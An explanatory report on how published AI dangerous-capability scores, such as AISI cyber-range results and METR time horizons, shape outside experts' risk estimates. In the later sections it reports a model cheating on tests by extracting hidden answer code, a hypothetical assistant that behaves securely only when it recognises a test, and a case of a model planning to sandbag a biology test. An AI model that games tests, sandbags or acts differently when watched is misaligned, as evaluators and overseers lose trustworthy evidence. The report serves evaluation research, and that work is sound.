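# How published dangerous-capability scores affect outside experts' own assessments of AI risk

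## Published capability scores and the experts who read them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or growing a pathogen. AI developers run some of these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators run others. Many results become public, for example as a success rate or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Biosecurity specialists, security researchers, forecasters, academics and civil servants use these scores when they judge how dangerous a model is.

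Published capability scores could improve or distort experts' own judgement of AI risk. A score from a careful test is evidence that an expert would be wrong to ignore. But an expert may also give the score more weight than it deserves, or skip a test of their own because somebody else has already run one. If fifty experts rely on the same score, any error in it can affect all their assessments. Researchers have run few direct experiments on AI experts, so much of the case for these effects rests on economic models and studies of other professions.

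### What the tests measure

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) first set out the idea in full in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They distinguished whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm from whether it has a propensity to do so. Dangerous-capability evaluations address the first question. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model's ability to break out of its environment and run copies of itself elsewhere). The researchers argued that developers need such tests because models learn skills in training that nobody set out to teach them.

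In one biology test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023, asks models to write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, automated graders mark each protocol from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that it lacks at least one component the experiment needs to succeed. AISI's staff then checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory to see whether the marks were meaningful.

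In cybersecurity, AISI builds "ranges", which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts with a network connection but no login credentials, and must gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

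Autonomy tests measure how much work a model can do without supervision. AISI gives models software tasks and has experts estimate how long each would take a skilled person. On tasks of an hour or more, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025. METR, a non-profit evaluator, popularised summarising such results as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. AISI has adopted the method for its cyber tasks.

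None of these tests measures harm. A model may write a protocol that a grader approves or beat a simulation, but experts need other evidence to judge whether it could help someone cause an outbreak or cripple a hospital. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a ladder to describe this inference gap. Every actor who wants to do harm already has some of the rungs (money, expertise, equipment, access), and a model adds a few more. The same model may get a well-equipped laboratory to the top but leave a novice near the bottom. An impressive skill is therefore a dangerous capability only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm.

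AISI's Zero Energy score may overstate or understate the danger the models pose. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and the simulated company had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. A router fault also let the models reach internal services more easily than they should have. Most of these caveats suggest that the score overstates the danger. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or a human helper might have got more out of the same models.

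A capability test generally gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in an early benchmark and 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it better tools.

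### Scores, threshold claims and risk ratings

Publishers release three kinds of "results", which readers easily confuse. A score is the outcome of a test, such as 12 runs out of 12 or 7 marks out of 10. A threshold claim is a statement that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold set by the publisher. A risk rating is the publisher's judgment of danger, such as "high" or "very low", based on scores and other evidence.

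OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also classified Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, one level above GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated "High". Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. SecurityWeek reported that this classification requires extra safeguards before release.

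No score on ExploitBench could settle that question, because the benchmark tests known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test Astra found and exploited two undisclosed flaws, which bears much more directly on the threshold than the 100% score does. But two flaws are not "many hardened real-world critical systems", so someone at OpenAI still had to make a judgement.

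Claims about whether a model has crossed a threshold also depend on how the threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in a risk report of August 2026. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model with the same scores could meet the old threshold but not the new one. An expert who compares this year's claim with last year's has to check both wordings before concluding anything about the models.

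A risk rating is even less directly tied to the test. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), written after a conference of more than 100 participants, describes the usual aim of a risk assessment as understanding how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on who can use the model, which safeguards are in place and what attackers want, and a capability test covers none of these. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its argument partly on experience with earlier models and on the incentives that training creates, so a reader can accept every score in such a document and still reject the rating.

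Irregular, a security firm outside OpenAI, tested Astra and reached a verdict that can't be inferred from any single score either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a sharp overall rise in cyber capability, yet on evasion Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", though it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, but Astra broke into it every time. These findings are compatible because each organisation built its own targets, but an expert who assumes that "hardened" means the same thing in both documents will misread them.

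### Who publishes the scores

Developers publish most of their results in model reports, which they usually call system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, among other things. It concludes overall that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, which is informative only to readers who also know what Anthropic found about that other model. Developers have good reasons to test in-house, and Shevlane and colleagues thought there was no substitute for it, because a developer's staff know how they built the model and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. However, in-house testing also means that developers are assessing their own work.

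Governments also publish results, through bodies such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, CAISI reported on an open-weight Chinese model, which anybody can download. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's results by comparison with other models, and says its cyber capabilities resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier. Among independent evaluators, METR publishes time horizons and reviews some developers' risk assessments, and firms such as Irregular test models before or around their release.

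### Four kinds of outside expert

An outside expert here is any person or body that judges a model's risk without belonging to the organisation that published the score. The same institution can publish one score and be an outside expert on another. AISI, for example, published the Zero Energy result but is an outside expert on OpenAI's ExploitBench result. The most important difference among experts is how much they can see beyond the published number, which divides them into roughly four groups.

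Reviewers with non-public access can run their own tests, sometimes before launch and sometimes with the safeguards switched off. They are the best placed to form a view independent of the developer's score, but the developer can withdraw their access, which makes it a weak basis for independence. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI was publishing results on OpenAI models again by December, so any break with OpenAI was temporary.

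Surveyed specialists and forecasters answer structured questions, usually with probabilities. A virologist might estimate the chance that a novice using a given model could complete a laboratory procedure, and a forecaster with a good track record might estimate the chance of a major AI-enabled attack by a certain date. Most of them have never tested the model. They rely on knowledge of their own field and whatever the survey organisers choose to show them, which makes them the easiest group to run experiments on.

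Academics and analysts who work from public documents make up the largest and most loosely defined group. A typical member is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he noted a jump to 62.8% on a test of how far an unreleased model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, then tried to work out from the outside why the company was holding the model back. Such readers can check a publisher's reasoning but rarely its measurements, and AISI deliberately keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret. Readers who rely on the press see even less. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the model's fastest run on Zero Energy, as the article explains further down, while the median run took about fifteen hours.

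Officials use scores to make decisions. On the day of the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In the passages quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh denied that the test proved AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but still urged organisations to strengthen their defences. He acted on the score without treating it as a measure of risk. The NCSC was not a wholly independent reader, since it had helped review the range's security design. Politicians are further removed from the tests. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces a warning by the British prime minister about self-improving AI to AISI research, including its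 finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every few months. An AI that completes cyber tasks is still far from one that builds itself, so a prime minister has to take most of the connection between them on trust.

### What a score can do to an estimate

The natural baseline is an independent estimate, which an expert forms from their own evidence before seeing the published score or other experts' answers. AISI had something like this for its own test, having predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Because it had committed to that prediction beforehand, it could tell afterwards how wrong it had been. AISI is the publisher here, so this is only an analogy for an outside expert. Without a prior estimate on record, people find it hard to reconstruct what they would have thought.

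A score can change an expert's initial estimate in several ways, sometimes at once. It may inform the expert, who then moves their estimate as far as the quality of the test warrants. It may also anchor them, so that they move further towards the number than its information justifies. If a specialist goes from 10% to 30% after reading a score, the change alone doesn't show whether they were learning or anchoring. To tell the difference, one has to know how informative the score was.

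When many experts use the same score, its flaws affect all of their estimates. If the router fault made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended, a hundred analysts who take "12 out of 12" at face value will all be too worried. If a flaw hides a capability, they will all be too little worried. Shevlane and colleagues had a similar concern when they listed "overtrust in evaluations" among the limits of the method. They feared that a false sense of security would let risky models through.

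Published scores also affect how much evidence experts gather before they form an opinion. Crowding out happens when experts gather less evidence of their own because a published score is available. A university group with a small budget, for example, may see little point in building a cyber range when AISI has spent five months on one. But a surprising score can also prompt new tests. AISI now plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models and to build a version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

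### Accuracy and independence

A published capability score can make experts' estimates of AI risk more accurate but less independent. The estimates may come closer to the truth, while one expert's errors become more correlated with another's.

Suppose a health ministry asks ten specialists how likely it is that a small criminal gang, using a particular AI model, could shut down a hospital's computers. One has investigated such gangs, another has run hospital networks, and a third knows how quickly hospitals patch their software. Each knows part of the problem and guesses the rest, so each estimate is poor. But some are too high and others too low, so averaging them cancels much of the error.

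Now all ten read the same test result before they answer. If the test is a good one, each specialist's answer will probably be more accurate than before. But the answers now cluster around the score, and any error in the score no longer cancels out in the average, because all ten share it. The answers also reflect less of the investigator's knowledge of gangs and the manager's knowledge of hospitals, which the ministry couldn't have found in a published document. The average may therefore be less accurate than before, even if each individual answer is more accurate. The ministry may not notice, because close agreement among ten experts looks like strong confirmation.

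Independent estimates are useful only if the experts have evidence to base them on. The average of ten independent guesses from people who know nothing about hospitals or hacking is worthless. If a shared score is much better than anything the experts have, they should all follow it closely, even though their estimates become less independent. The effect of a shared score therefore depends heavily on how good it is compared with the experts' own evidence, and on when they see it. In an estimate-first procedure, experts record an independent estimate, then see the score, and then may revise. The ministry gets both the original estimates and the improved ones.

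Accuracy is also harder to check than whether experts committed to an answer before they saw the score. Checking accuracy requires an outcome to compare with, and for catastrophes that have never happened there may be none for years, or ever. Checking for an earlier answer only requires that somebody asked the experts in time and recorded what they said.

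## How noisy the scores are and how much weight they deserve

Precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, is the usual measure of how noisy a score is, and so of how far an expert should move towards it. An estimate with twice the typical error of another has a quarter of the precision. METR's time horizons are a useful example because METR publishes an interval around each figure and has written at length about what the interval leaves out.

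### Combining a score with an independent estimate

Suppose an expert makes an independent estimate of some quantity and then reads a published score for the same quantity. If the two errors are unrelated, and neither estimate leans systematically high or low, the most accurate combination is an average in which each number counts in proportion to its precision:

weight on the score = score's precision ÷ (score's precision + expert's precision)

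The expert's own estimate gets the remaining weight. This is the textbook statistical rule for how people should combine evidence, and experts may not follow it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An expert who has used the model on similar software tasks might put it at 2 hours, with a 95% range from 40 minutes to 6 hours. Time horizon estimates tend to be off by a factor, such as two, rather than by a fixed number of minutes, so the calculation uses logarithms.

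A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, so on a log scale the standard deviation is 0.62 for the score and 0.56 for the expert's estimate. The precisions (1 ÷ variance) are about 2.6 and 3.2, which gives the score a weight of 2.6 ÷ 5.8, or about 0.45. The expert's estimate moves 45% of the way from 2 hours to 4 hours 49 minutes on the same log scale, to about 3 hours. The expert can also be a little more confident, with a new range of roughly 1 hour 20 minutes to 6 hours 40 minutes.

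But METR's interval may leave out some sources of error. If the unreported uncertainty doubles the score's standard deviation, its precision falls to a quarter. The score's weight then drops to about 0.17, and the expert's updated estimate should be only about 2 hours 20 minutes.

Doubling would be justified if there were an extra, independent error of roughly a factor of eight in either direction. The errors METR has found in its own statistics are much smaller than that, but an error that large is quite plausible when an expert uses the scores to judge a different kind of work from the kind METR tested. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

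METR's own practice suggests a milder adjustment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. A benchmark index put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's range is about a third wider than the statistical interval on a log scale. If the two ranges express the same degree of confidence, an expert who widened the Opus 4.5 interval by the same proportion would give the score a weight of about 0.31 and reach an estimate of about 2 hours 40 minutes.

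The Opus 4.5 interval is also lopsided: its upper end is more than four times the central figure, while the central figure is less than three times the lower end. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from limited data. An expert who agrees could estimate the score's error from the lower half of the interval alone, which raises the weight to about 0.56 and the answer to about 3 hours 15 minutes. Even with a simple rule, then, reasonable experts can read the same interval differently and get noticeably different answers.

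In January, METR (2026) re-measured Opus 4.5 on a larger set of tasks and got 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Because this interval is narrower, the same expert should now give the score a weight of about 0.7 and move to about 4 hours. The expert should start again from 2 hours, not from the 3 hours they reached after the first figure, because most of the tasks behind the new figure were also behind the old one and would otherwise be counted twice. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, lists a later figure of about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4.

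### What METR's interval covers

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half. METR calculates an interval for h with a bootstrap. It redraws its data at random many times (first task families, then tasks within them, then attempts), refits the curve each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the horizon estimates.

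The method captures only errors that vary from one redraw to the next.

| Source of error | Does the interval cover it? | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in individual runs | Yes | Either |
| Choice of tasks | Yes, for tasks like those already in the suite | Either |
| Choice of curve and errors in task lengths | No | Too high for the strongest recent models |
| How to count cheating runs | No | Either |
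| Faulty tasks | No | Either |
| Selective reporting | No | Towards the result the publisher prefers |
| Failure to draw out what a model can do | No | Too low |

METR thinks the choice of tasks affects results most, often shifting them by a factor of two in either direction. When it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Most of the new estimates were inside the old bootstrap intervals, which is reassuring evidence that those intervals were reasonable.

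However, a bootstrap only resamples tasks already in the suite, and none of those is longer than 30 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR labels any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

A handful of tasks can therefore change the result a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks METR keeps private. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. METR's best guess was that the model is good at this type of task and that small numbers of tasks give noisy results.

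### Errors in the curve and the task lengths

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The old method penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This inflated the time horizons of strong models, and the correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. The intervals did not reflect this error because METR had applied the same penalty in every redraw.

The choice of curve can also lower a model's score when its performance improves. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' time horizons by up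 to 35%.

The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, so the strongest models get credit for longer tasks than they solved. One method of correcting for this would cut the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

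METR found that reasonable alternatives mostly gave answers inside its existing intervals, but those intervals would be wider if they accounted for these errors. More importantly, most of the errors raise the scores of recent models. The precision-weighting rule assumes that errors are as likely to be upward as downward, so giving such a score less weight doesn't correct the bias. It is better to lower the score first, by whatever amount seems justified, and then weight it.

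### Cheating and faulty tasks

The choice of how to score cheating affected GPT-5.6 Sol's result more than statistical uncertainty did. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.

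Each of these intervals assumes one way of scoring. A reader whose own estimate was as precise as that of the expert above would give the 11.3-hour figure a weight of about one half if they saw only that figure, and the 71-hour figure less than a tenth if they saw only that one. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results from OpenAI and from the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR thus gave its own test little weight and relied on what it already knew, as one should under the rule when a score is this noisy.

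Faulty tasks are a more ordinary problem. When METR enlarged its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. For 13 of the 53, it changed only the estimate of how long a person would take. Resampling the tasks doesn't reveal these faults. They have a limited effect on a 50% time horizon, but they would make a measure of very high reliability useless. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR's method would put its 99% time horizon at zero.

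### Selective reporting

A score can also mislead when other results go unpublished. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

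To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have ranked above those four models without improving its own. The researchers also entered two different candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

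If a publisher repeats the same noisy test ten times and releases the highest result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The interval around it will look the same as if the test had been run once, because it describes the noise in a single test and the reader doesn't know about the other nine. In its simulation of the market for AI models, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) assumes rather than observes that a developer's published score is always the highest noisy measurement so far, so it never falls.

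Neither paper measured selective reporting in dangerous-capability evaluations, where developers' incentives are less clear than on Chatbot Arena, where they all want a high rank. A high score for hacking may advertise a model's skill, but it may also oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. Selective reporting could therefore lower published scores as easily as raise them. Reporting the best result is sometimes appropriate, as when testers try several tools or prompts to find out how much the model can do. But if they repeat the same set-up and report only the highest-scoring run, they are selecting noise, and readers can rarely tell which method was used.

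Developers can also withhold the evidence behind an outside reviewer's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review of its rate of progress, and according to Infobae it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information.

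METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its chart should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR lacks the capacity to test them all. It commits to publishing any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. This makes it harder to hide an unwelcome number, but METR still judges which estimates meet that standard.

### Why low scores need a different reading

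Poor tools can make a score too low, as the GPT-4 Turbo example showed, and the choice of testing software can affect scores even in routine testing. When METR moved the same tasks to different software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR thinks both models probably performed slightly better with the older software.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the idea of tests as a lower bound into a mathematical model. They place all dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, and each AI system has a true level on that scale. Tests at or below the true level may detect the capability, depending on how sensitive they are. Tests above the true level always fail. The evaluators report the highest level they detected, so their report may fall short of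 the truth but can never exceed it. The chance that they report level y or lower is

exp(−S)

where S is the sensitivity of the tests added up over the whole stretch between y and the true level (formally, the integral of the sensitivity rate over that stretch).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system's true level is 8, the threshold at which a government becomes concerned is 6, and the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit everywhere on the scale. Then S is 1, and the evaluators have a 37% chance of missing that the system has crossed the threshold. On average they will report a level of about 6. If they double the sensitivity, the chance of a miss falls to 14% and the average report rises to about 7. But if nobody has built tests for levels between 6 and 8, S is zero over that range and the evaluators will never report anything above 6. The system could then improve from 6 to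 8 without any change in its published results. Bova and colleagues warn about this bias, which grows as AI systems advance while the tests stay the same.

An expert might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is at level 8 and a 50% chance that it is below the threshold. If the model's assumptions hold, a positive finding would make the expert certain that the system is at level 8. A negative finding would lower the expert's estimate from 50% to 27% with the weaker tests and to 12% with the stronger ones. A low score is therefore evidence of safety, but its strength depends on the sensitivity of the tests, which Bova and colleagues admit is difficult to estimate.

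The precision-weighting rule doesn't account for this asymmetry, because it moves an expert's estimate towards the score by the same proportion from either side. If tests give a lower bound, an expert whose estimate is below the published level should raise it at least to that level, while an expert with a higher estimate should lower it only as far as the sensitivity of the tests justifies.

Negative results are weaker evidence still if a model can tell when it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case it would write insecure code on 1% of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned appears to fall below 1 in 20,000. That calculation assumes the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use. If a misaligned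 assistant recognised every test and wrote only secure code in response, it would pass all 1,000, and the chance that it is misaligned would still be 50%.

Their example is about whether a model will misbehave, but the same reasoning applies to sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a capability test. They reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 read, before a biology test, that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning it planned to give some wrong answers, then reconsidered and submitted the correct ones. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is trying its best, though this one episode doesn't show that sandbagging has distorted any published score.

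High scores are also open to question. Bova and colleagues assume in their model that an AI system never passes a test above its true level, but when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it did something very like passing a test above its level. Experts should ask whether a high score reflects genuine success, and how hard the testers tried when a score is low.

### What METR says readers get wrong

METR's staff often complain that people misread their chart. The writer Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into it. These are the impressions of people who see a lot of commentary on their own work, and they don't show how many experts misread the chart.

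The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a person. The most basic misreading is to treat them as how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An expert who takes "16 hours" to mean that a model could operate unattended inside a company's network for that long is drawing a conclusion about danger that the score doesn't support.

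Readers also forget that a 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to fail half the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so nobody could safely give it all tasks of that length. Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%, based on the same data. METR is less confident in its 80% figures because it derives both figures from one simple curve, and a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% time horizon.

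METR's task lengths also depend on who was timed. The human testers were skilled professionals, but they came to each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might be much quicker.

Readers treat the figures as more exact than they are. A main co-author of METR's original paper wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than single figures, because a quirk in the tasks tends to affect all models alike. Even so, he saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

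Some critics think the chart misleads even people who read it correctly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically marked tests favour neat, well-defined tasks, and that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. METR accepts much of this, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. A score can therefore overstate what a model would do in an ordinary job, even when it understates what the model could do on METR's tasks.

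METR is now changing what it measures. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, chosen for their relevance to AI research. The full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but their scores depend on the markers' opinions.

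The author who doubted the exact figure for Opus 4.5 still stands by the long-run trend. Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so whether GPT-2 managed half a second or three seconds hardly affects the overall slope. An expert can reasonably give the trend much more weight than any single point on it, and many forecasters build on it. The recent part of the trend is less certain. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if METR has misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

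## How experts changed their risk estimates when given test results

A few studies have recorded how specialists in cybersecurity and biology use test results in practice. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, ran two of them, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran two more.

Most of the questions in these studies were hypothetical, asking experts how likely the harm would be if a model could pass a particular test. The answers show what experts think a result would mean, but not how they would respond to learning that a real model had passed. Only FRI's study of a laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site reports asking its experts again after a real result.

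### A hacking benchmark and a criminal group

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to use an AI model's results on a hacking benchmark to estimate the chance of success at one step of a cybercrime. In the scenario, a criminal group uses carefully targeted emails to trick its way into a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The researchers split the risk into six parts: how many groups would try, how often, the chance of success at each of three steps, and the damage. The experts estimated only the chance that the group creates and deploys working malware once it has got in. They had to assume that the criminals could use all of the model's capabilities, so their estimates didn't account for safeguards.

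The benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver typically finds and exploits a weakness in a small program to reach a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles that resembled malware work, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. They described each puzzle to the experts and asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. These experts therefore knew more about what the model had to do than readers of most published scores.

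The researchers also supplied a starting point of 25%, which professional forecasters in another study had given as the group's chance without AI. The experts then had seven and a half minutes per task to read it and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss each other's answers, and two and a half minutes to revise.

The experts put the criminals' chance at 30–35% with late-2024 models such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

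Those figures come from very few people. The researchers invited twenty experts. Nine attended, and two of them left after the first hour. Conversations after the workshop showed that two others had misread the question, so the researchers excluded their answers. The raw table contains five complete sets of answers and two partial ones. One participant also co-wrote the paper.

### Two groups that read the same tasks differently

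The researchers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and gave both groups the same material. Group A had four people and Group B had three for the first two tasks, and each group had one fewer for the rest. The averages below come from the final estimates in the raw table.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
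| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The two groups agreed about a model that can solve only the easiest task, but their estimates were 34 percentage points apart for one that can solve the hardest. The published range of 40–65% comes from pooling their answers. The five final answers for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, so none fell within that range. The experts had split into two fairly confident groups, but a minister who read only "40–65%" would think they were unsure.

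Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that the puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware development is messy and involves many connected ones. It also argued that few people know how to get good work out of a model. Both arguments are reasonable, and another puzzle result couldn't settle the disagreement, because the groups disagreed about whether solving puzzles shows that a model would help criminals.

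This is a clear example of the inference gap. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more such puzzles won't help but that uplift studies would, because uplift studies measure something closer to the harm. They also suggested that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter for real-world use, rather than from having too few measurements. Five people are too few to establish this, but what they did is consistent with it.

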